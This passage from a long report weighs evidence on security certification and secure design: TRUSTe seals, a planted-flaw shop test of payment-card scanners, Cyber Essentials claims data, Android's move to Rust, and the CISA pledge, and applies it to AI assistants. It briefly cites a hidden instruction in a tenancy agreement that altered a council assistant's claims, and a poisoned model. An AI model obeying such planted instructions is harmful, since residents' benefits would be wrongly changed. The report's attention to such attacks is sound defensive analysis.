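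SiteAdvisor also tested for things that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. The study shows that the seal was a poor guide to what users cared about, though many of them seem to have read it as one. It doesn't show that TRUSTe misapplied its rules.

The seal appears to have become less reliable over time. By SiteAdvisor's later data, none of the 28 sites that held it in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 that held it in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and that dubious sites could then profit from it until users caught on. He had to assume that sites had not changed their behaviour over those years, so the trend is less certain than the comparison between sites.

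BBBOnLine's rival seal did better, and 284 of its 287 sites in the sample were trustworthy. Because only three failed, the difference from uncertified sites isn't statistically significant, but there was no sign of serious adverse selection. Industry sources credited BBBOnLine's detailed evaluation of each applicant, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. The detailed evaluations created a backlog. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

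An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is closer to BBBOnLine's approach than to TRUSTe's, because an independent auditor examines the company's records. But the company normally chooses and pays the auditor, just as TRUSTe's customers chose and paid TRUSTe.

### A shop with 35 flaws

Edelman could see only which sites had a seal. In 2019, Rahaman and colleagues tested the checkers directly. They built a working online shop, planted 35 security flaws in it, and hired commercial scanning services to certify it under the payment-card industry's standard. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of the flaws, and the industry's rules required shops to fix 26 of those.

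The researchers tested six scanning services, four of which were on the industry council's approved list. Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers then fixed only the flaws it required them to fix and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop passed. A real shop could have kept the remaining flaws and still held a certificate.

| Price of the service | Approved | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
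|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

Price was a poor guide to how well a service performed. The $2,995 and $495 services gave identical results because one used the other's scanning system, and the $250 service left fewer flaws than either. Both unapproved services did worse than all the approved ones, though the researchers rightly draw no conclusion from two cases.

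Some of the failures were technical. None of the six noticed that the shop sent passwords over an unencrypted connection, or found the two login pages that inserted a visitor's text directly into a database command. The researchers acknowledge that the second kind of flaw is hard to detect from outside.

Other failures are harder to excuse. All six scanners detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure under the industry's guidelines, but only two made the researchers fix it. The $2,995 service found 17 flaws and demanded repairs to ten. Better detection would not have helped there, because the service passed the shop despite knowing about the flaws.

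Commercial pressure is a plausible reason, since a strict scanning company can lose customers to a competitor that will certify them. In 2007, Jeremiah Grossman of WhiteHat Security, itself an approved scanning company, told eWEEK's *Security Experts* that some customers wanted to argue about the severity of their flaws because they needed to pass. His firm sent them to a competitor it thought would pass them.

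The researchers then ran a gentler set of 17 tests on 1,203 real websites that took card payments, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. However, they didn't see the sites' certificates, and assumed that the sites had passed a scan because banks require one. The most common flaw, on 63% of sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, which takes an attacker some effort to exploit. More worryingly, 14% of sites sent sensitive information unencrypted.

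The experiment is seven years old and covered automatic scans, not on-site audits. It measured flaws rather than break-ins, so it doesn't show whether certified firms suffer fewer incidents. Still, the shop was easier to assess than an AI system. The researchers knew exactly which flaws were present, and the industry had published guidelines on which ones to fail. An assessor of the council's assistant has no complete list of its flaws and no such guidelines.

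### The Delve allegations

A recent dispute over audits of ordinary company security involves Delve, a venture-backed start-up whose software automates the work of getting certified. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), accused it in *Delve* of faking evidence and of writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without a real check. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) lists the documents concerned as ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor gives an opinion on a service company's controls.

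Delve's founders deny this. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, they called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" by a malicious actor and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context. Delve left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, but the alleged fabrication by Delve has not been established, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on it.

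Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, argues that the case reveals a gap between what a report contains and what happens inside the supplier. This argument depends on the accusations being true. Whether or not they are, a customer with one of the disputed reports had little way of telling from the report alone whether anyone had done the work. IANS warns that if certificates prove flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal exposure.

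### What would make auditors stricter

Accreditation is the usual remedy, but the payment-card experiment shows its limits. To be approved, a scanning company has to pay a fee and pass a supervised trial on a test system. The four approved services had presumably done so, yet they still certified a shop with between seven and 18 detectable flaws. A trial shows what a scanner can do under the industry council's supervision, but much less about what the company will overlook for a paying customer.

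Edelman proposed making certifiers liable when their checks fall below a reasonable standard of care. At the time, TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications, so it could largely ignore the consequences of a mistake. Liability would change that, but certifiers would spend more on checking and insurance and pass the cost on. Some might refuse unusual systems or small clients. Edelman notes that similar claims against credit-rating agencies and financial auditors have had mixed results. Liability would be harder to apply to AI because a court would ask what a competent assessor should have done, and without TS 104 216 or something like it there is no agreed answer.

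A regulator or accreditor could also re-audit certificates at random. If it rechecked a tenth of the certificates in the illustrative example, with a team as strict as the stricter auditor, about 22 of the laxer auditor's 89 rechecked companies would fail, compared with about 12 of the stricter auditor's 73. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance, so the regulator would need a bigger sample or several years of results to tell the auditors apart. Each recheck costs about as much as an original audit and takes up the time of a company that may have done nothing wrong. Even so, the prospect of a recheck might make auditors more careful before anyone had enough data to rank them.

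Requiring publication would be easier. Edelman suggested that regulators make certifiers publish complaints, or collect and count complaints themselves, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a certified site to change anything. People might have questioned that record sooner if a regulator had published it every year. Publishing full audit reports is riskier, because they can show attackers where to look, and a company that expects publication may show its auditors less. A certifier could instead publish the scope, the exclusions, the sample size and the number of failures found, which would give the council most of what it needs to interpret the certificate.

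The payment-card researchers' method, which cost them $1,198 in scanning fees, may be the best value of all. An accreditor could build a benefits assistant with known weaknesses, such as a second route into the database and logs that nobody reads, and submit it to certifiers under an invented company's name. This would cost considerably more than testing a website scanner, because the accreditor would have to supply staff for the auditors to interview and months of plausible records. But the accreditor would know in advance what a competent auditor should find, and could estimate how often certifiers pass a system that should fail.

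## Do organisations that meet security standards suffer fewer incidents?

No published study appears to compare incident rates at organisations that conform to an AI security standard with rates at those that don't. There has been little time for one, since EN 304 223 became a European Standard only in December 2025. The best evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity, especially from Cyber Essentials, a British government certificate that dates from 2014. Organisations that hold it make far fewer insurance claims than those that don't. The scheme probably accounts for some of the difference, but nobody has worked out how much.

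### The nearest evidence on AI

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) come closest to answering this question in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*. They took 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They used keyword searches and similar automated checks to look for signs that the organisations involved had followed nine provisions of the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and EU data protection law. In 77.1% of cases, they found no sign of the monitoring that the AI Act asks for once a system is in use.

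In 77% of the 480 cases, there is no public evidence that the organisation did any monitoring. But every case is an incident, so the data don't show how common this is among organisations that had no incident. Few companies publish details of their monitoring, and if the figure is also 77% for organisations without an incident, the data give no reason to think that monitoring helps.

Mumtaz and colleagues also found that organisations had at least partly complied with the monitoring rule in 87.5% of the incidents they detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of those exposed by journalists, users or other outsiders. They warn that the first figure covers only 24 incidents, and that well-run organisations may fix many problems before anyone hears of them. Part of the gap also follows from their definition of compliance, because one of the signs they used was how the incident came to light.

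In IBM's latest survey on data breaches (IBM, 2026), about one in five organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls on their AI. But most organisations lack them anyway; only 40% used any access controls on AI models and data, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*.

Joos (2026) gives the sample as 602 companies. By a rough calculation, about 120 of them had an AI-related breach, and about ten of those had proper controls. If 241 of the 602 had proper controls, about 4% of them suffered such a breach, compared with about 30% of the rest.

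That would be a big difference, but the comparison mixes "proper" controls with "any" controls. A company with weak controls counts among the 40% that have some and, if attackers get in, also among the 92% that lacked proper ones, which makes controls look more effective than they are. The survey also asked about only one safeguard, and conforming to a whole standard requires much more than that.

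Research on AI assurance has mostly not examined whether assurance reduces incidents. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a way to grade the evidence behind an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but acknowledges that it doesn't establish that using this method would prevent future incidents. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) cites a review of responsible-AI tools in which about two-thirds of the tools had no evidence of being usable or effective in practice.

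Some of the evidence from ordinary cybersecurity should carry over to AI assistants, because they run on servers, accounts and databases like any other software. Joos reports that in about one in five of the companies with AI incidents, attackers got in through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. Findings about passwords and updates apply more or less directly to these attacks. They don't help much with a hidden instruction in a tenancy agreement, which no software update reliably stops. Experience with certificates also carries over, because firms are likely to apply for them for similar reasons.

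### The record of Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials has five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. They are meant to stop common attacks that use widely available tools, not a skilled attacker who has picked a particular victim. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment, someone at board level signs it, and an outside assessor reviews it. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

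The choice of controls has a sensible basis. According to the NCSC brochure *Cyber Essentials*, government analysts investigated attacks on several large organisations and concluded that one or more of the scheme's five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing.

Laboratory work supports the same conclusion. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the British technology department (DSIT) commissioned from Pye Tait Consulting, cites two studies by Such and colleagues. In 2015 they found that the Cyber Essentials controls mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, and that none was mitigated without the controls. In a 2019 paper, they found 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one of the firms they considered. The controls fully mitigated 69% of these, partly mitigated 29%, and did not mitigate 1.5%.

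Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, explain why real firms would probably do worse. The 2019 work used four hypothetical company networks and assumed that firms install updates on time, which many don't. It also drew vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers choose which ones to exploit. Only about 5% of vulnerabilities are ever exploited, so a random sample of 200 would include about ten that attackers use. Some attackers don't need a vulnerability, because they can persuade an employee to pay a false invoice even when the computer is fully updated.

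Using 2022 insurance claims data, NCSC reported that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. By October 2024 the figure had risen to 92%, and Feryal Clark, the minister for cyber security, said in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that "we can now prove" the scheme's benefits.

That goes too far, because none of these official statements gives the number of claims, and they describe the 92% figure differently. Clark applied it to organisations "with Cyber Essentials", while the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page applies it to those with the "controls in place", which could include uncertified ones. Neither mentions a shared policy.

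The number of claims could be very small. In DSIT's survey, 55% of users took the free insurance that comes with certification, which would be about 17,000 of the 31,294 organisations certified at the time. The insurer At-Bay reported a claim rate of 0.12% in a study of email security. At that rate, 17,000 organisations would make about 20 claims. An 80% reduction would leave about four claims and a 92% reduction fewer than two, so the improvement between the two official figures might be only two or three fewer claims.

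DSIT's evaluation contains little about incidents. Its survey covered 606 organisations that held or had once held the certificate and 516 that never had. The evaluators didn't try to measure the certificate's effect on successful attacks, because attacks are infrequent and firms may not disclose them. They asked mostly about confidence and behaviour. Among users, 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats.

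Organisations' confidence in their own security is a poor substitute for data on incidents. In the survey, 96% of users agreed that their organisation takes cybersecurity seriously, as did 94% of organisations that had never been certified. The evaluators suspected that the uncertified group was overconfident. They may be right, but the same doubt would then apply to the users' answers.

One question asked users whether they had noticed fewer cyber incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risk from suppliers. Eight per cent had, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say. On the day this result came out, Clark said that organisations which require the certificate from third parties "experience fewer third party cyber incidents".

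### How a useless certificate could look effective

Careful firms may be more likely to get certified. This selection effect can produce a large gap in incident rates between certified and uncertified firms, even if certification has no effect.

Suppose that careful firms have a 0.5% chance of making an insurance claim in a given year and careless firms have a 4% chance, whether or not they are certified. Suppose also that 90% of certified firms are careful, compared with 30% of uncertified firms.

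| | 10,000 certified firms | 10,000 uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Their claims | 45 | 15 |
| Careless firms | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Their claims | 40 | 280 |
| All claims | 85 | 295 |

The certified firms make 71% fewer claims, and an advertisement for the certificate could truthfully say so.

Now suppose the certificate cuts every holder's risk by 30%. Claims from certified firms fall from 85 to about 60, which is 80% fewer than 295. The official figure of 80% is therefore compatible with a true effect of 30%, or of 80% if the two groups of firms were equally careful to begin with.

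Certified firms do seem to differ from others in ways that go beyond the scheme's five controls. According to survey results that DSIT cites, 66% of businesses with Cyber Essentials had a formal incident response plan, compared with 18% of other businesses. Their boards were also more likely to have held security training (59% against 15%). The scheme may have prompted some of this activity, and 76% of users said they had taken further measures. But users also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the certificate.

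Applicants are a small and unusual group. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* noted that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations were certified in early 2024. NCSC gives the scheme's failure rate as 1.1%, so almost every applicant passes. Some no doubt fix problems in order to pass, which is the purpose of the scheme, but any sorting of careful from careless firms happens mainly when firms decide whether to apply.

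### Replies to the selection argument

The 80% figure compares firms with the same insurance policy, so narrower cover can't explain why certified firms made fewer claims. The firms may still have differed in how careful they were.

Certified firms may also make fewer claims because some forget they are insured. Certification comes with £25,000 of free cover for eligible British organisations with a turnover under £20 million. If the comparison uses that policy, certified firms received it as an extra, while uncertified firms must have obtained it some other way.

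Many firms certify because they have to. In DSIT's survey, 35% gave a contract requirement as their main reason, 17% gave a customer's requirement, and only 16% mainly wanted to improve their security. This weakens the argument that certified firms have fewer incidents because they were more careful to begin with, since a firm that certifies to win a contract hasn't shown that it is careful. It doesn't rule that argument out, because firms that win contracts to handle government data may already have had better security than the average firm.

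With the claim rates in the table, selection alone could produce a gap of at most 87.5%, and only if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless. For selection alone to produce a gap of 92%, careless firms would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as careful ones, which seems a lot. However, if the 92% comparison included larger firms with different policies, size could account for some of the gap.

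The laboratory results show how meeting a standard could reduce incidents. Closing an unneeded service or installing an update removes a way for attackers to get in, so it very likely prevents some break-ins. The laboratory results can't establish whether the reduction is 20% or 80%.

St James's Place, a British wealth management company, asked the more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus. Its head of cyber security reported a fall of around 80% in security incidents, according to an NCSC brochure that gives neither the counts nor the period. The firms didn't volunteer, so selection is a much weaker explanation here than in the insurance data. But there was no comparison group, and the company may have introduced other measures at the same time. It may also have acted after an unusually bad year, in which case incidents would probably have fallen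 anyway.

The evidence therefore supports a real effect of uncertain size. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a British defence think tank, told The Record that with so few organisations certified, it was hard to know whether the scheme was worth its cost.

### What share prices can tell us about ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 lets organisations choose more of their own safeguards than Cyber Essentials does, which makes it more similar to ISO/IEC 42001. Several researchers have used share prices to study the effect of ISO/IEC 27001 certification. They estimate what a company's shares would normally have returned over the few days around a certification, and attribute any difference from the actual return to the news of the certification.

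Studies of security certification and share prices have produced conflicting results. In *The stock market impact of information security investments*, Malliouris and Simpson (2019) found that share prices did worse than expected for 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications around the world, but better than expected for 145 Cyber Essentials certifications among large British companies. Earlier work by Deane and colleagues on 111 announcements in the United States had found a gain of 0.72% for ISO/IEC 27001.

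Even if these studies agreed, they would measure investors' reactions, not breaches. Investors react to how they expect a certificate to affect profits, whether by winning contracts or by preventing attacks. A fall in the share price might mean that investors think the certificate is expensive. Malliouris and Simpson also suggest that investors may suspect the company has had a breach it didn't publicise.

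That suspicion has some basis, because breached firms are more likely to invest in security the following year. If firms often get certified after an attack, and attackers tend to return to the same targets, certified firms could suffer more incidents than others even if certification helps. Simply counting breaches at certified and uncertified firms could therefore overstate or understate the benefit of certification.

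Other research that Malliouris and Simpson cite found that voluntary, proactive security investments led to fewer security failures. This doesn't show that a mandate would have the same effect on firms that don't want to invest.

Using a management standard may not ensure basic protection. In DSIT's survey, 42% of the 53 organisations that used ISO/IEC 27001 but had never held Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small and the organisations assessed themselves, but a council shown an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate still shouldn't assume that the supplier installs updates promptly.

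### Insurers' evidence on single controls

Insurers have begun to compare the security measures their customers report with the claims those customers later make. Unlike a comparison of certificates, this can suggest which parts of a standard reduce incidents.

The broker Marsh matched questionnaires to claims and other reported events from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the claim rate among organisations that answered "no" by the rate among those that answered "yes". Woods and Seymour report these ratios:

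| Control | How many times likelier a claim was without it |
|---|---|
| Hardening (switching off unneeded features and using secure settings) | 5.58 |
| Managing administrators' privileges | 2.92 |
| Monitoring laptops, servers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor login | 1.44 |

Marsh looked at each control separately, so an organisation that does everything well raises the score of every control it has. The table is therefore not a reliable ranking of what to buy.

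Comparing organisations that have a security measure with those that don't can mislead. Organisations with multi-factor login paid the ransom in 69% of cases, compared with 81% for those without it. A second login factor does nothing to restore encrypted files, so organisations with multi-factor login probably paid less often because they also tend to have better recovery plans.

Microsoft found that multi-factor login cut the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99%, but it came last among the eleven controls that Marsh tested. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations may apply it inconsistently. For example, a council that requires two factors from its caseworkers but forgets an old administrator account could truthfully answer "yes" on the questionnaire. Woods and Seymour also suggest that Marsh's customers may face more capable attackers.

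Another insurer, Coalition, found that customers were 3.69 times as likely to claim if they ran software that its maker no longer supported. In *Effective cyber hygiene*, a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re (Toh, Wood and Xiong, 2023), the strongest predictor of a claim was the organisation's revenue, and the strongest technical predictor was how quickly it installed updates. If a study does not account for size, a certificate can easily appear to reduce claims when certified organisations claim less because they are smaller.

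Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, that linked security measures to outcomes in real systems exposed to real attackers. They found that reducing the number of ways into a network was the most effective measure, followed by installing updates quickly. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and many came from companies with products to sell. That commercial interest is somewhat less worrying for the top two measures, because both are mostly routine work for an IT department and hard to sell as products.

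They conclude that how an organisation carries out a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that the evidence doesn't support mandating specific controls. The first conclusion points to a weakness in EN 304 223, because compliance mostly depends on whether an activity took place. If two councils both have an update policy, but one installs updates in two days and the other in two months, the second will be much more exposed to attack.

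The conclusion about mandates is more debatable. A lack of evidence for mandates isn't evidence that they fail, and one study in the review supports using a checklist. Gandal and colleagues surveyed Israeli firms and found that six fairly easy measures, including strong passwords and regular updates, were associated with a fall from 80% to 42% in the share of firms reporting an attack. The firms reported both their own security and the attacks on them, so selection and faulty memory could account for some of this. A mandate could also set a performance requirement, such as a maximum number of days for urgent updates, but most vulnerabilities are never exploited, so a rule covering all of them would waste a lot of work.

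### Why incidents are hard to count

All this research depends on counting incidents, and organisations that monitor their systems closely find more of them. Suppose an uncertified council has ten incidents in a year and notices three. A certified council has five but notices four, because its staff read the logs. The certified council would record more incidents, although it had half as many.

Insurance claims avoid some of this because they involve a loss that someone reported. But a firm may not make a claim if it doesn't know it was attacked, worries about its reputation, or lost less than its deductible. Toh and colleagues add that only about 6% to 13% of British corporations have cyber insurance, and those may behave differently from the rest.

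Counts of vulnerabilities are easier to obtain than counts of incidents, but they depend partly on how actively people look for and report flaws. A developer that invites outsiders to report flaws will have a longer public list than one that ignores such reports. Similarly, a widely used firewall certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, attracts more researchers than an obscure uncertified one, so more of its flaws are found. The counts also give a flaw that nobody exploits the same weight as one that let attackers into a thousand companies.

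The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* argues that governments lack the measurements to tell whether cybersecurity is getting better or worse nationally, which also makes it hard to rank security practices by how well they work.

People don't yet agree on what counts as an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. If a caseworker had spotted the letting agent's tenancy agreement before it changed any claim, the event could have counted as an incident for the database but not for the OECD. It is also unclear whether the 60 claims that the agreement altered count as one incident or 60. A certified organisation could halve its incident rate just by changing how it counts incidents.

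Automatic monitoring won't find every incident either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people who worked with or used the services, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. But a resident whose benefit is slightly too low because of a poisoned model may never suspect the assistant.

### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would have to keep careful firms from being overrepresented in the certified group, and the simplest way is a lottery. The British government has already funded help with Cyber Essentials Plus for 554 small organisations. If more applied for the next round than it could afford to help, it could choose among them at random and help the rest a year later. Careful and careless firms would then be spread about evenly between the two groups. Researchers could give both groups the same free insurance,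 so that both had the same reason to report a loss.

Such a trial would need many firms. Suppose 3% would normally make a claim in a year and the scheme halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 1,500 firms in each group. With 554 firms split in two, they could expect about eight claims from one group and four from the other, a difference that might well be due to chance. If the normal claim rate were At-Bay's 0.12%, they would need about 39,000 firms in each group, more than the 37,298 basic certificates issued in the year to March 2025. Researchers would then have to run the trial for many years or measure something more common than claims.

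They would also have to compare all the winners with all the losers, including winners that never got certified. Firms that follow through are likely to be more careful already, so counting only those winners would bring back the selection bias. If only half the winners got certified, the difference between the groups would shrink by half, and the trial would need about 7,000 firms in each group instead of 1,500.

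A large buyer could get a similar result by phasing in a requirement. In October 2024 several of Britain's biggest banks agreed to explore a larger role for Cyber Essentials in checking their suppliers. The banks could divide those suppliers at random into three groups and require certification from one more group each year. They could then compare incidents at suppliers already covered by the requirement with incidents at those still waiting, since a general rise in attacks would affect both. St James's Place had nearly enough firms to do this with two groups.

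When a requirement is phased in, suppliers that know their turn is coming may improve early, which would hide part of the effect. Others may give up the contract instead of certifying, and if the researchers lose track of them, the remaining suppliers will look safer than the original group.

A government could adapt this design to AI by offering randomly chosen councils free help in meeting EN 304 223 and comparing them with councils that had to wait. Britain has only a few hundred councils, so serious incidents would probably be too rare to compare. With the councils' permission, researchers could instead send each council's AI assistant the same harmless test documents every month and count how many assistants changed a record they shouldn't have. This would measure weakness rather than harm, but councils that find more incidents because they read their logs carefully would no longer look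 less secure.

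## Which weaknesses can be removed by design?

The case for secure by design is that the maker has to get a design right once, while people have to follow a procedure correctly every time.

Suppose a software firm's programmers have written 2,000 database commands that include text typed by a customer. They know the safe way to write these commands and use it 99% of the time, which leaves 20 open to attack, and an attacker needs only one. The firm could instead give them a code library that accepts only the safe form, so that a programmer who made the mistake would get an error message. The flaw would become rare but not impossible, because someone could still bypass the library. Reviewers could search for the few places where that happens instead of reading all 2,000 commands.

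### Memory-safe languages in Android

Google has published the best measurements of such a change. They concern memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a task. For example, a program might reserve space for 100 characters but accept 120, and an attacker who chooses the extra 20 carefully can sometimes take control of the device. In the programming languages C and C++, preventing these flaws is largely up to the programmer. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin have checks that reject most such code or stop the program before it does damage.

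In 2019, memory-safety flaws made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android, Google's phone operating system. Google put the share at 35% in 2022, and it had fallen to 24% by 2024, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. In November 2025, Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share for that year was below 20%. The year was not over, but Android's 90-day patch window made the figure unlikely to change much.

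Google achieved this by writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, without rewriting most of the old code. Engineers keep finding and fixing flaws in old code, so the total number of flaws falls if new code adds few.

The drop in the memory-safety share exaggerates the improvement a little. The number of memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024. Combined with the percentages, these counts imply that Android had about 70 flaws of other kinds in 2019 and perhaps 150 in 2024. Better searching may explain that rise, but the rise alone would have lowered the memory-safety share. The number of memory-safety flaws is firmer evidence of improvement, and it fell by more than three-quarters.

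Vander Stoep also compares Rust directly with C and C++. Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++. A rate based on a single flaw is uncertain, and attackers have had much longer to search the older code. However, if the Rust code contained five more undiscovered flaws, its rate would still be about 800 times lower, and it would need about 5,000 flaws to match the C and C++ rate.

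Google was also improving its other defences over these years, so the new languages don't account for the whole fall. For example, Android's memory allocator, the software that hands out memory to programs, leaves guarded gaps between some blocks of memory, and these made the one Rust flaw impossible to exploit. That flaw was in code marked "unsafe", where programmers may do things that the language normally forbids, such as controlling hardware directly. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. Reviewers know where to find it, which is a big advantage over code in which any line might be dangerous.

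Safer code may not be slower to write. At Google, Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and engineers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers. It didn't assign projects to languages at random, though, so Rust may have had some of the easier work.

Other products could probably benefit, but the evidence is weaker. *How Memory-Safe is IoT?* (2024) examined the built-in software of 502 routers and similar devices and estimated that ideal memory protection would cut known vulnerabilities by a factor of about 3.5, and nearly eliminate the most serious ones. This estimate is an upper bound because it assumes the protection works perfectly, and the study did not test the protection on routers.

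### Banning the universal default password

Google chose to change its languages. A government can also make a design compulsory, as the UK did with default passwords.

A universal default password is a single password that the maker sets on every unit of a product, so anyone who learns it can log in to any unit whose owner hasn't changed it. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying about 60 common factory logins. A great many customers had not changed their passwords, although manuals had for years included instructions to do so.

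Since 29 April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has required makers of consumer connected products sold in the UK to give each unit its own password or have the user set one. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The rule is unusually easy to check, since an inspector can buy two cameras and compare their passwords. It doesn't stop an owner from choosing "123456", but an attacker can no longer look up one password and use it on a whole product line.

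Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the ban's effect on attacks. Measuring it would be hard because millions of older devices remain in use and the same camera may be on sale in countries without a ban. If makers changed their products worldwide to satisfy the UK, a comparison of British homes with homes elsewhere would show no benefit even though the law had worked everywhere. A cheaper study would test the same makers' models from before and after April 2024. That would at least show whether makers comply, and complying with this rule removes the weakness.

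### What CISA's pledge achieved

The United States tried persuasion. In May 2024, CISA launched a voluntary pledge with 68 companies. It covers business software, not consumer devices, so it hardly overlaps with the British ban. According to CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, signers promise a good-faith effort over one year towards seven goals:

- more customers using multi-factor login
- fewer default passwords
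- fewer flaws of at least one whole class, which the company picks
- more customers installing security patches
- a published policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without fear of legal action
- prompt and complete entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities
- logs that help customers investigate break-ins

Only the goals on default passwords and classes of flaw aim to remove weaknesses from the product. The goals on multi-factor login and automatic patching are closer to security by default, and the rest help people deal with flaws that remain.

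Six months in, 248 companies had signed. Jack Cable, who helped run the programme, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that perhaps 15 reports showed concrete, measurable progress. He thought this exceeded expectations. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* describes what five of the larger signers had done:

| Company | What it reported | What a buyer would still want to know |
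|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in multi-factor login for the first time since April 2024 | What share of its customers that is |
| Okta | 91% of administrators used multi-factor login | The figure for everyone else |
| Fortinet | Automatic updates on entry-level devices had "measurably increased" patching | By how much |
| Microsoft | Multi-factor login became compulsory for three cloud services | How many accounts were without it before |
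| Sophos | It had met the "core requirements" of all seven goals | The evidence for each |

A buyer can't rank these companies. Two of them give numbers for multi-factor login, but one is a count of customers and the other a percentage of administrators. CISA allowed this by letting signers decide how to demonstrate progress, which made it easier for very different companies to join. Cable acknowledged that CISA had no single source of data on default passwords or classes of flaw and relied on what companies published.

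The reports also don't show how much difference the pledge made. Amazon said it was already "well aligned" on the day it signed, Fortinet had met several goals beforehand, and Sophos already required multi-factor login. Some of the other improvements would probably have happened anyway. CISA also couldn't measure the pledge's effect just by counting disclosed vulnerabilities because, as it warns, a company doing this work well may disclose more of them at first.

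The first 68 companies reached their deadline in May 2025. The following month, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page listed ten companies. The list was incomplete, since it omitted Okta and Sophos, which had both described their progress to a journalist. Still, most signers had apparently not produced a report that CISA could link to. CISA neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that companies keep it. Cable had hoped a civil-society group would review progress independently, but no such review appears to exist.

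By then the programme had lost its leaders. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their departures in April 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that software companies had resisted an earlier version of the pledge that contained firmer commitments, and that CISA's acting director expected the agency's approach to "evolve". In January 2026 the White House budget office also stopped requiring federal agencies to get a statement from software makers that they follow secure development practices. Agencies may still ask for one, according to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*.

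The pledge still exists, and CISA listed 367 signers in July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*. That is about 100 more than in CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, an apparently older list that includes Microsoft and Scale AI but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. CISA lacks the staff to press signers, so the growth may mean only that signing takes little effort. The agency was "still recovering from major workforce cuts" when it published a four-year strategy in October, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*.

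Two weeks later, the programme's former leaders started a non-profit to continue the work, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue that the many flaws AI tools now find belong to classes that were already common 20 years ago. They plan to measure the state of software security, which would fill the biggest gap in the pledge, but they are still looking for money and partners.

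### AI weaknesses that have a remedy

Much of an AI system is ordinary software, and for many of its weaknesses engineers already know what to build.

| Weakness | Design remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can do more than its job needs | The database refuses every other action | Misuse of the permissions it does need |
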